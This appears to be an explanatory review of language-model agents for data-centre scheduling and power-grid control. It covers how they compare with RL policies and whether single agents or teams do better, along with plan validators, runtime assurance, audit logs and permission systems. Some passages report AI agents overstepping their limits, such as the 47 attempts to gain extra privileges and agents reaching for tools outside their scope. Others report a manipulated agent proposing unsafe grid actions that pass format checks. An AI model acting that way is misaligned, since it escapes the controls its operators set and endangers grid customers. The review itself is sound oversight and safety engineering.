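Naug and colleagues write that the trees match the RL policy's performance, but in these figures the trees do worse. On the cooling towers, the better tree kept only about a quarter of the expert's improvement over the standard rules. On the cabinets, it scored slightly below the rules. The weighting helped a little on the towers and a great deal on the cabinets.

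The cabinet controller has to divide coolant among three branches, in shares that add up to 1. The tree did this poorly, with an average error of 0.28 on the second branch's share. Naug and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of sampling from the probability distribution that the expert uses for the valves.

The trees are also large. The cooling-tower tree has 848 possible endings and takes up to 17 questions to reach one, while the valve tree has 1,993 endings and takes up to 28. An operator could follow a single decision but would not read the whole tree. The top of the cooling-tower tree is still informative, because nearly every question in the first five or six levels is about either the temperature of the water leaving the tower or the wet-bulb temperature. The wet-bulb temperature combines the heat and humidity of the outdoor air and limits how far a tower can cool water.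 An engineer would expect a sensible controller to use these two measurements first. Software can also check all 848 endings for a forbidden action, which nobody can do with a language model's possible replies.

In Naug and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned language models beat the RL policy they had learned from, the standard rules, and the same kinds of model given only a few examples in the prompt. A version of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had the lowest average server temperatures and the lowest cooling-tower power. The researchers scored the language models on temperature and power but the trees on reward, so the results don't show how much performance an operator would give up by choosing a tree over a language model.

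### The student outscores the expert on three sites

Guillen-Perez and colleagues report a similar result for job scheduling. They compared their distilled model with its RL expert and the lowest-carbon rule on three data centres, the same number as in its training.

| Controller | CO2 | Cost | Late tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-carbon rule | 24.63 t | $10,131 | 1.33% | 112 min |
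| RL expert | 22.91 t | $8,974 | 1.56% | 1,095 min |
| Distilled language model | 22.51 t | $8,817 | 1.15% | 355 min |

The language model produced 9% less carbon and cost 13% less than the rule, but its delay was three times as long. It also beat the expert on all four measures, though by less than 2% on carbon and cost. The paper gives no error ranges for this test. In the 30-day tests on five sites, the RL scheduler's results varied between runs by about 2.5% for carbon and 4.5% for cost, so the language model's lead over the expert on those two measures could easily be luck.

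The difference in delay is much harder to attribute to chance. A faithful copy would have delayed jobs about as long as the expert did, but the student cut the delay by two-thirds, so it must often have made different decisions. Fine-tuning may have removed some of the expert's erratic choices. In the main tests, the RL scheduler picked its actions at random according to their probabilities, so it would occasionally pick an odd one, which a student that always gives the most likely answer would avoid. The language model's general knowledge may also have helped. Guillen-Perez and colleagues don't report how often the student chose the same action as the expert, which would help to separate these explanations.

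For an operator, the gap between student and expert matters more than the score. If the student behaves differently, tests of the RL expert provide little evidence about the safety of the language model that replaces it, so the student needs its own tests.

The RL scheduler in the 30-day tests finished a quarter of its tasks late, while this expert finished 1.56% late, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Guillen-Perez and colleagues describe the figures as averages per timestep. But 24 tonnes of CO2 in 15 minutes would be more than 200 times the rate in the 30-day tests, so the figures are probably totals over an unstated period.

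The rule is also a weak baseline on cost because it ignores prices. In the 30-day tests, a rule that followed the cheapest electricity cost 6% less than the lowest-carbon rule, but this comparison doesn't include the cheaper rule.

### Five and ten sites

An RL network built for three sites can't accept a fourth, but a language model can, because the extra site only lengthens its input text. Guillen-Perez and colleagues tested this advantage by giving the model clusters of five and ten data centres, which it had not been trained on.

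Replacing the rule-based controller with the language model cut carbon by 5% with both five and ten sites. With five sites, carbon fell from 62.76 to 59.55 tonnes and late tasks from 1.48% to 1.08%. With ten, carbon fell from 131.81 to 125.10 tonnes and late tasks from 1.95% to 1.19%. This is the best evidence that the distilled model learned something general about placing jobs, because a model that had only memorised "send it to the third site" would have done badly.

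However, the saving is smaller than the 9% on three sites, and the larger tests leave out cost, delay and the RL expert. The researchers couldn't include the old network, but they could have trained a new one for each cluster. Without that comparison, an operator can't tell how much performance is lost by using the language model to avoid retraining.

### The missing score for the team

All these results come from a single distilled model, but Guillen-Perez and colleagues present them in the same part of the paper as the six-agent team, so readers could easily credit the team with the savings. Their results list one controller, "Our LLM", and their description of the method ends with one fine-tuned model. The appendix gives settings for the rule-based schedulers, the RL schedulers and the learned cooling controller, but has no section on the language model or the team. The paper therefore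 contains no measurement of the six agents working together. Naug and colleagues likewise report scores for their distilled control models but not for the full set of agents around them.

The team could do worse than the distilled model on its own. The model learned to choose an action directly from a state, whereas the planner has to follow a strategy that another agent wrote. The RL expert's records contain no strategies, so an agent can't learn from them how to write or follow one. A fair test would run the distilled model alone and the whole team on the same jobs, and measure the computing each used. Until someone does that, the best evidence comes from experiments elsewhere that compare one agent with several.

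### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of language model, task and team design, giving single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and reasoning budget. In one of the four team designs, a coordinator divides the work among the other agents and checks what they return. This design's average success rates were as follows.

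| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. The best and worst cases differ in how well the work divides. Assessing a company divides well, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads the company's financial filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent crafts an item in Minecraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages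 about the job. Agents that worked separately with nobody to check them did worst, with a fall of 70% on the Minecraft tasks.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The command-line tasks show that extra agents don't always help even when a single agent's success rate is low. The evidence for the threshold also weakened when the researchers accounted for their 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks, and they downgraded the effect behind it to a "directional pattern".

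Teams were expensive even when they did no better. The design with a coordinator took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and was about a third as efficient by the paper's measure of success per token. (A token is a word or part of a word, and companies usually charge for language models by the token.)

The cycle in DCcluster-Opt looks more like the Minecraft tasks than the financial ones, because the planner can't start until the analyst has finished, and the validator can't start until there is a plan. The six-agent team divides the work by stage, which makes it easier to follow but doesn't let the agents work in parallel. A different design might divide the work better, for example by having a separate agent study each site at the same time.

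### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect teams to struggle. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

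where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal agent with C will therefore make no more errors than an ideal agent that has only M.

In DCcluster-Opt's worked example, the second site's electricity was nearly as clean as the third's. If the analyst writes only that the third site has low-carbon electricity, a planner without the readings can't identify the second site as a good alternative, and may send no jobs there even when the third site is filling up.

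Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four language models and five team designs. Each system had the same number of thinking tokens. Most teams beat the single agent with 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for agents that debated and 37.6% for agents that worked in sequence. At larger budgets, the single agent was also either the best system or statistically tied with the best. The gaps are small, so it is fair to conclude that the teams added little beyond the extra computing they normally use.

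The theorem assumes the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this gets bad enough. A description of ten data centres and hundreds of waiting jobs might be such a case. The theorem also covers only messages derived from C. A validator that runs a plan through a physical simulation adds new information, but a single agent could call the same simulation, so this supports using a simulator more than it supports using a team.

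### Tests on grids, buildings and servers

Three experiments from the second half of 2026 compare one agent with several on infrastructure problems, and they disagree.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) sets the task closest to daily grid engineering. Power-flow software calculates the voltages and flows across a grid. When it fails to find a solution, an engineer has to work out why. In these cases the grid lacked reactive power, which keeps voltages up. The agents could adjust a generator's voltage, switch a device that supplies or absorbs reactive power, or change a transformer's setting, taking one small step at a time, up to ten. A simulator checked whether they had succeeded.

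Mansutti and colleagues tried seven language models on 46 cases for each of two grids. Each model worked as a chatbot that had to give its whole list of actions at once, as a single agent that could use tools and see the result of each step, and as a team of an analyst, an executor and an orchestrator. The single agents generally beat the chatbots. The teams cost more and took longer than the single agents, without consistently solving more cases. Because the teams used more computing, this result is stronger evidence against them than a tie on equal budgets would be. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between systems mean little. The experiment cost about $978 in model fees, or roughly 50 cents per attempt.

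The result for buildings was very different. *B2G-Agent* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that handles requests between grid operators and building managers, such as a request to cut demand at a certain hour. A translator puts the grid's request into terms a building manager can use, an actor runs simulations and optimisation software, and a reviewer looks for errors and sends faulty work back. On 200 artificial tasks, the team succeeded 69% of the time and a single agent 38%. A gain from specialists is plausible here, because the single agent scored below Kim and colleagues' threshold and the task combines two fields with different vocabularies.

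However, a single agent could also use much of this team's design. The translator searches a library of technical terms, the actor builds its plan from a register of tools, and the reviewer keeps a memory of past failures. The team's performance can be credited to the division of labour only if a single agent with the same library, register and memory does worse. The team exchanges information rather than operating equipment, and it still failed on almost a third of the tasks.

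*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Constrained Multi-Objective Container Placement* (Sarkar, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) studies how to place 100 applications on 25 machines in a data centre, a problem close to the one in DCcluster-Opt. A power agent argues for using little power, and an affinity agent argues for putting applications on machines that suit them. A placement agent decides, and a rearrangement agent may then move or swap applications. The researchers compared each version of the system with a simple rule that always picks the placement that adds the least power.

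| Agents | Power use | Preferred placements | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +4.1% | +14.2% | 0.20 million |
| Two: placement, rearrangement | −1.0% | +19.9% | 0.34 million |
| Three: power, affinity, placement | +2.9% | +20.1% | 1.86 million |
| All four | −8.4% | +39.3% | 1.94 million |

A single agent used more power than the simple rule, and the full team used considerably less. But the team also used nearly ten times as many tokens as the single agent, and the researchers didn't test a single agent with the same token budget.

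The table also suggests that the rearrangement agent mattered more than the number of agents. The two debaters and the placement agent used more than five times as many tokens as the two-agent version and consumed more power. Adding the rearrangement agent to those three turned a 2.9% increase in power into an 8.4% cut, while using only 4% more tokens. That agent can correct earlier placements, but only with changes that improve one goal without harming the other. A short program could apply the same test to every possible swap.

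Changing the language model made a larger difference than any of this. When the full team was limited to one round of debate, it cut power by 3.4% with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and by 16.6% with Claude Opus 4.6, using almost the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that their power-grid team's results depended on the model. An operator with money to spend on better decisions might therefore do well to try a stronger model before adding agents.

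The full team needed about 90 minutes for 100 placements on one graphics chip. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that a run costs about 50 cents with Llama or $10 with Claude and saves roughly $100 of electricity, though the saving depends on how long the applications run. The delay is harder to accept than the cost in a system that has to react. At 54 seconds per placement, a team on the same hardware could place about 16 jobs in one of DCcluster-Opt's 15-minute rounds, while the RL scheduler completes a whole round in a few hundredths of a second.

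## Checking a plan before it is carried out

A slow team of agents could still be useful if it stopped bad plans before they reached the equipment. Guillen-Perez and colleagues call their validator "a critical safety component", but how much safety it adds depends on what it checks. The weakest checks look only at how a command is written, while the strongest protection is hardware that cuts the power whatever the agents decide.

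Suppose two identical power lines run side by side into a town. Each carries 70 MW and is rated at 100 MW, the most it can carry without overheating. An agent proposes to open (disconnect) one line for maintenance. The other line would then have to carry all 140 MW the town needs.

| Check | What it examines | Result for this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Names, data types and permitted ranges | Accepts it, because the line exists and "open" is a valid command |
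| Written rules | Limits and procedures that people stated in advance | Accepts it, unless a rule covers these two lines |
| Simulation | The predicted state of the grid afterwards | Rejects it, because 140 MW exceeds 100 MW |
| Independent protection | The real current in the line | Disconnects the second line, and the town loses its supply |

Independent protection is the strongest safeguard because it measures the real current and no message from an agent can delay it. But it acts late, and the relay protects the line by cutting power to the town, so it can't replace a check on the plan.

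The same arithmetic shows that this grid was one fault away from an overload even before the plan, because if a fault disconnected either line, the other would have to carry 140 MW. Engineers find such weak points by simulating the loss of each line or transformer in turn, which they call contingency analysis. A validator that simulates only the planned state would miss these weak points.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, compared checking a command's format with simulating its effect. The tests used a standard model grid with 14 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A random generator stood in for an agent that an attacker had manipulated, and it proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. All were correctly formatted, so the format check let every one through. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the agent's instructions let through 210. A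 check that simulated each action blocked all 421, and usually took less than half a millisecond per action.

The result of zero mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to check them.

The DCcluster-Opt validator makes only the two weaker kinds of check, on format and on operational rules that the paper doesn't list. Guillen-Perez and colleagues don't describe simulating the plan, although their simulator can cover the next 24 hours in about two to six seconds. Such a simulation could reveal a queue building up at a favoured site if it had forecasts of new jobs, prices and carbon intensity. The simulator does have a rule that sends jobs home whatever the agents decide, but it applies only once the jobs are already late.

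Simple checks on commands are still useful, because they take little effort and can catch mistakes that a simulation may miss. Nowaczyk recommends designing commands so that sending one twice has no further effect. If a software fault repeats an instruction to cut a district's demand by 10%, demand falls to 81% of its original level instead of 90%. An instruction to set demand to 90% of its original level avoids this problem.

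### Grid-Agent's loop

Grid-Agent, the team that repairs faults on power grids, checks its plans by simulation. It looks for three kinds of violation:

- **Voltage:** the voltage at a bus is outside its permitted range, so V_i < V_min or V_i > V_max.
- **Overload:** the power or current in a line exceeds its rating, for example S_ij > S_ij^max for the line between buses i and j.
- **Disconnection:** a bus has lost its connection to the main grid.

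To find these violations, the software solves the power-flow equations, which express the physical balance of power at every bus. For ordinary (active) power, the equation is

P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j [G_ij cos(δ_i − δ_j) + B_ij sin(δ_i − δ_j)]

Here P_i is the net power that enters the grid at bus i, δ_i is the voltage angle there, and G_ij and B_ij describe the electrical connection between buses i and j. A similar equation covers reactive power. Each equation contains the voltages of neighbouring buses, so the solver has to find values that satisfy all the equations at once. Operating one switch can therefore change flows across the whole grid, and nobody can tell whether a plan is safe just by reading it.

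Zhang and colleagues describe the following cycle:

1. The software copies the network and lists its violations.
2. The planner receives a description of the network and the permitted actions, and returns a list of commands.
3. The executor checks that each command is well formed and won't prevent the solver from finding a solution, then applies it to the copy.
4. The solver recalculates the state of the copy after each action. If no violations remain, the software skips the rest of the plan.
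5. The validator accepts the result if it resolves the violations without creating new ones. If the plan hasn't improved the grid, the software restores the earlier copy and asks for another plan.

The paper's text describes the rollback in the last step, but its printed algorithm does not include it. The algorithm carries the changes from each failed attempt into the next. After a maximum number of attempts, it returns the modified network even if violations remain. Anyone who built the system from the algorithm alone would have to add the rollback and a final test.

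The order of the actions matters too. Suppose the town has a third, identical line as a spare, normally switched off. A plan to switch off one of the working lines and then switch on the spare ends safely, with 70 MW on each line in use, but between the two steps one line carries all 140 MW and is overloaded. Switching on the spare first avoids this. Grid-Agent's printed algorithm recalculates the grid's state after every action, but only uses the result to check whether the repair is complete. A stricter validator would also reject any plan with an unsafe intermediate state.

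Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three standard model networks.

| Network | Type | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus | Transmission | Two voltage violations with three overloads; a simpler overload case |
| CIGRE medium-voltage | Distribution | 14 simultaneous violations; a fault that isolated 5 buses |
| IEEE 69-bus | Distribution | 18 violations; 29 violations; a fault that isolated 13 buses |

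Grid-Agent resolved every scenario with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash as its planner. Its success rate was 63% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44% with GPT-4.1 nano. The 69-bus network was the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but seven attempts can't produce a success rate of 63% or 44%, so the researchers probably repeated some scenarios.

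In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that Grid-Agent mitigates violations better than "baseline approaches", but they report only experiments that compare the six language models with one another. They leave a comparison with conventional optimisation software to future work. This is a serious gap, because each network has only three to nine controllable elements. If these were all simple switches, a program could simulate every combination, at most 512 per network. Batteries and partial cuts in demand add many more options, but a conventional search could still be a strong competitor.

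The comparison would also show how good the accepted plans are. A validator that checks only for violations will accept a plan that cuts off more customers than necessary, as long as the remaining grid stays within its limits.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, built a similar system, GridDebugAgent, to diagnose and repair grids after the loss of equipment. It did much less well, fully repairing 17 of 39 cases and reducing the total number of violations by 52.3%. The cases differ from Grid-Agent's, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but GridDebugAgent's results are a reason not to expect 100% success elsewhere. Even when a validator blocks a bad repair, a person or an agent still has to find one that works.

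### Leaving the arithmetic to solvers

A language model can write a plausible figure for the load on a power line without calculating it. Rojas and colleagues therefore propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a check. GridMind, a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, follows much the same principle, but it answers engineers' questions about grids rather than operating them.

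*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) uses separate agents to find the cheapest safe output for each generator and to analyse contingencies. When an engineer asks what would happen if a line failed, a language model identifies the grid and the line, then writes a structured request to a conventional solver. The software stores the results in labelled fields, such as total cost and lowest voltage, and checks that the solver reached a solution and that supply and demand balance. The language model then explains the stored results.

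The model's instructions include "Never fabricate solver outputs", but a model can fail to follow an instruction or miscopy a number. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a stricter design for grid control rooms. The language model chooses tools and explains results, but ordinary software inserts every number into the reply. The model can't bypass this software, which also waits for human approval before any action that would change something.

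In GridMind's tests, all six language models solved a standard 118-bus grid every time. When asked for the five lines whose loss would do the most damage, five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 mini listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found a problem the others missed; otherwise, its answer was wrong. The disagreement could arise even if every number came from the solver, because the language model still decides which results to request and how to rank them.

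A sample session in the paper shows another weakness. GridMind reports that it has solved the 118-bus grid, but lists 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation. The 374 MW gap is far larger than the paper's balance check should allow. The session lists 53 generators, while a table in the paper lists 54, so the generation total probably leaves one out. If so, the solver's answer may be sound and the summary wrong. The language model pointed out the gap and recommended an investigation, but the checks had still accepted the result as a solution.

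In *GridMind*, an Argonne National Laboratory article for the public, Kim says that all numerical results come from tested tools and that the team's system verifies them before the user sees them. The sample session suggests that verification needs to cover the summary as well as the solver, because a number from a trusted tool can still have a misleading label.

### Runtime assurance and shields

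Plans can be checked whether they come from a team of agents or another kind of controller. Engineers developed runtime assurance to make complex controllers safer while they run, whatever is inside them. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a complex, unverified controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers verify the backup and the monitor in advance, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always safe. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

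*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a choice between two commands:

- u_act = u_des, if the predicted next state is in C_S
- u_act = u_b, otherwise

u_des is the command the complex controller requests, u_b is the command the backup would send, and u_act is the command the equipment receives. C_S is the set of states that count as safe. It usually has to be smaller than the set of states within the physical limits, because the backup needs time to work.

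Suppose the air entering a rack of servers must stay below 32°C, and a learned controller is letting it warm by 0.5°C a minute. If the backup cooling takes six minutes to take effect, the air will warm by another 3°C after the monitor switches to it, so the monitor has to act by 29°C. If the monitor takes a reading only every five minutes, it may have to act at 26.5°C, since the air could warm by another 2.5°C before the next reading. A wider margin is safer but leaves the learned controller less room to save energy.

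The designers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. Nowaczyk observes that systems with fast and slow layers usually fail because the layers are poorly coordinated, for example when it is unclear which one has authority. A system that switched back as soon as the temperature fell to 28.9°C could soon need the backup again.

A safety shield applies a similar idea to RL by rejecting unsafe actions before they take effect. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes one for a learned grid controller. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and divides the predicted load on every line by that line's limit. If the highest ratio is above 1, it rejects the action. Opening one of the town's two lines would give a ratio of 140/100, or 1.4. The policy learns to run the grid well without being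 given these limits, which the shield enforces separately. Looking one step ahead is fast, but the shield can accept an action that leads to trouble several steps later.

Google's learned cooling controller already had comparable protection, with checks in both its own software and the local control system. The data-centre scheduler in DCcluster-Opt could be protected too, since the same simulation of the next 24 hours would work whether the list of destinations came from an RL network, a language model or a rule.

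In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested several such checks on 1,654 requests to let solar panels feed more power into a distribution grid. The checks did not depend on who or what made a request, so the results apply equally to an AI agent and a conventional optimiser. An operator who wants every plan checked therefore doesn't need a team of agents.

Language models may have an advantage over RL policies when a checker rejects an action. Rafy's checker lists the limits the action would break, and a language model can use that list to revise its plan. An RL policy would normally just propose another action, unless it had been trained to use the list. But a single language model can use the list as well as a team can, and the reason for the rejection comes from the checker rather than from the agents.

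### What a checker can miss

A simulation is only as accurate as its data. If faulty meters showed 45 MW on each of the town's lines instead of 70 MW, the simulation would predict 90 MW on the remaining line and accept the plan. An error in the grid model can also lead it to accept an unsafe plan. Suppose the records list each line's rating as 150 MW when it is actually 120 MW. The simulation would correctly predict a flow of 140 MW and still accept the plan.

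Rafy tested errors of this size. When the real ratings of all lines were 20% below those in the model, the checker let through 30% of unsafe actions. When the measured demand at each bus was off by up to 20%, it let through 5.6%. Demand errors can partly cancel out because some readings are too high and others too low, whereas the rating errors all made the checker more likely to accept unsafe actions. An operator could use lower ratings in the model as a precaution, but the checker would then reject more safe actions.

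Checking a plan with a physical simulation instead of a second language model still leaves a risk of shared mistakes, because the planner and the simulator may rely on the same faulty records. In Xia's tests, an ordinary simulation check approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data and records were sound. It approved 24% when the electrical resistance and reactance of one line were 60% higher than recorded, and 42% when the records put a solar panel on the wrong one of the grid's three phases. It approved unsafe requests much more often when the measurements had been deliberately falsified.

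Xia reduced these errors by adding evidence from a separate source. The improved check used readings from customers' electricity meters. It also tried up to half of the requested change first and compared the grid's response with the prediction. It approved 12% of unsafe requests when the phase records were wrong and 10% when the line data were wrong. However, it also rejected 22% of safe requests under normal conditions, compared with 3% for the ordinary check. All the requests in the study were close to the voltage limit, so it would probably reject a smaller share of safe requests in everyday use.

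Language models sometimes looked for such evidence without being told to. In a further test with wrong phase records, each model worked alone and could consult the customers' meters. A script that relied on the simulation caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe cases, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caused four, Sonnet 5.5 caused one and Opus 5.5 caused none. The ability to seek further evidence is an advantage over an optimiser that uses only a fixed set of inputs, but in safe conditions the three models released only 68–76% of the solar power that they could have allowed. Applying Xia's improved check to their decisions reduced their total violations with wrong phase records from five to one.

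A checker can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, however accurate its data. Rafy's checker doesn't calculate voltages, so it can't reject a plan for causing a dangerous one. Grid-Agent does calculate them, but its power-flow equations describe the grid after it has settled, not during the disturbance beforehand. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) stress that hazards can come from gaps in a system's specification as well as from broken components. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues ran into this problem when they had to define every bad situation in advance.

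A plan can also stay within every limit and still serve the wrong goal. The RL scheduler in DCcluster-Opt sent correctly formatted commands to real sites and still finished a quarter of its tasks late. A validator could reject plans that would make too many tasks late, but someone would first have to decide how many late tasks are acceptable.

Most runtime assurance guards against more immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods for cars focus on things like avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead tests whether a command leaves the car able to complete its mission, which includes reaching its checkpoints and avoiding restricted areas. A similar check for data centres could test whether a plan leaves enough free capacity to finish the waiting jobs on time.

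Rafy acknowledges that even a checker of this kind can't determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate. If a manager tells the controller to cut carbon and sets no limit on delays, a plan that makes thousands of users wait can pass every check.

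## Recording what the agents did and tracing a fault

When a plan passes every check and thousands of users still wait, somebody has to work out why from whatever the controller recorded at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability. An operator can start an audit after an incident but has to build in auditability beforehand, because nobody can recover a sensor reading that the software threw away.

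Guillen-Perez and colleagues call their language model's written explanations "auditable, human-readable decision logs". The published example gives the destinations, the reasons and some of the readings. It leaves out the time, the model version, the checks, the person responsible and what happened to the jobs afterwards, all of which an auditor would need.

### The record of one decision

*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) calls for three linked kinds of record: the evidence behind a decision, a trace of how the system reached it, and the outcome. The short sample below records the decision to send job T-12 to the third data centre and defer T-13. The carbon and capacity figures come from the worked example in DCcluster-Opt, and the other details are invented.

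| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Jobs T-12 and T-13, 14 March, 18:00 cycle |
| Authority | R. Silva, duty operator. Shift order 31: may move or defer jobs among three sites until 22:00 |
| Readings | Carbon intensity 0.194, 0.120 and 0.112 kg/kWh, measured 17:45, received 17:58 |
| Software | Analyst model 7, prompt 14. Planner model 3, prompt 9. Random seed 5521 |
| Messages | Full text from the sensor agent, the analyst and the planner |
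| Tool calls | Capacity query for the third site, 18:00:12. Result: 40% of processors and 67% of graphics chips free |
| Checks | Format: passed. Site numbers: passed. Simulation: not run |
| Action | [3, 0], sent 18:00:41, accepted 18:00:42 |
| Outcome | T-12 ran at the third site from 18:25 to 21:10, before its 21:30 deadline. T-13 went to the second site at 18:15 |

The record includes both when each reading was taken and when the controller received it, because the controller could otherwise treat an old figure as current. The entry "not run" matters as much as "passed", since without it an auditor could assume that the plan had passed a simulation. The software has to add the outcome hours later. It should take the job's location from the site itself, since overdue jobs return to their home site regardless of the plan.

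The log should record messages in full. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou point out that if a trace holds only a summary of the evidence, the auditor depends on how well the model summarised it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the code around the model assembles each prompt and compresses the history of a long conversation. The analyst may therefore receive something different from what the sensor agent sent, so the log should also keep the exact prompt that each model received.

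*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every request one agent makes to another, including the identity of both agents, the task that led to the request, the permissions used and the result. An auditor can then follow a command back through several agents to the person who started the work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the record to fine-tuning and deployment, which would let the auditor see when one planner model replaced another.

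A controller that decides every 15 minutes produces 35,040 of these records a year. If each took up a megabyte, a year's log would fill 35 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone can store. But Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn of delays and large storage needs in systems with many components that record continuously. They also warn that the log itself becomes a security risk, because it contains sensitive details of how the system operates.

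The auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the log. One common protection is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and includes it in the next one. If someone later edits a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the following record. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator should keep a recent one somewhere else.

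Nian and colleagues found that checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a team of language models. But few developers seem to have taken even basic precautions. The same researchers counted 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects.

### Whose authority an agent acts under

The name in the sample record is useful only if the software enforces the limits of that person's authority. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, describes a system that does this for AI agents that help run a cloud network. The system gives every agent action a compound identity, which combines the credentials of the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity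 and the circumstances, such as the incident under investigation. An agent can do only what all three allow, so it can never have more power than the person who delegated the work.

Each request has to pass five layers of permission, and any layer can refuse it:

| Layer | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to an approved security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the service that connects to devices |
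| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name a production environment in the request |
| Context | It may act only during an open incident, on at most ten devices |

Riskier actions need stricter approval. Agents can do diagnostic reads under their standing permissions. For a configuration change, an agent must hand over to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The extra permission for the change lasts at most eight hours. Several people must approve each operation that changes a production system, and an agent can't start the request.

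Malik and colleagues report eight months of use with more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks, across hundreds of data centres. They found no unauthorised writes, meaning changes that the rules didn't permit, and the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents carried out about 450 operations a day. (The abstract mentions thousands a day, but that figure includes the playbooks.)

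These results are good evidence that the permissions held, but weaker evidence that the agents made good decisions, because when an agent recommends the wrong playbook, the resulting change is still authorised. The rules also barred agents from writing to network devices or core platform services, which ruled out many of the most dangerous mistakes. This restriction was needed because the agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, often because the language model had hallucinated an ability.

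Two of the limitations that Malik and colleagues acknowledge would affect a data-centre scheduler. The person who delegates must have an active session, so a controller that runs all night needs somebody logged in all night. That person's name would appear on 96 decisions a day, including many they had never looked at. The system also controls each agent separately and doesn't fully deal with one agent's output becoming another's input. The agents in DCcluster-Opt are linked in this way, so a read-only sensor agent could still influence every command the executor sends.

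### Why a decision may not repeat

An investigator will often want to rerun a decision, first to see whether the same thing happens and then with one input changed. This is fairly easy for a small RL network if the log includes the random seed, but much harder for a team of language models.

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. Even then, the output can vary because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 101. A server that handles many requests at once may change the order. *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that the small rounding difference can change which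 word is most probable, and the rest of the text then follows from the new word. Software that keeps the order of the arithmetic the same removes this problem, but it restricts how servers can divide up the work.

An operator that runs its own model is better placed to reproduce what an agent did when tracing a fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The operator can also keep the weights of every version. If an outside provider updates the model behind a product name, customers may be unable to run the old one.

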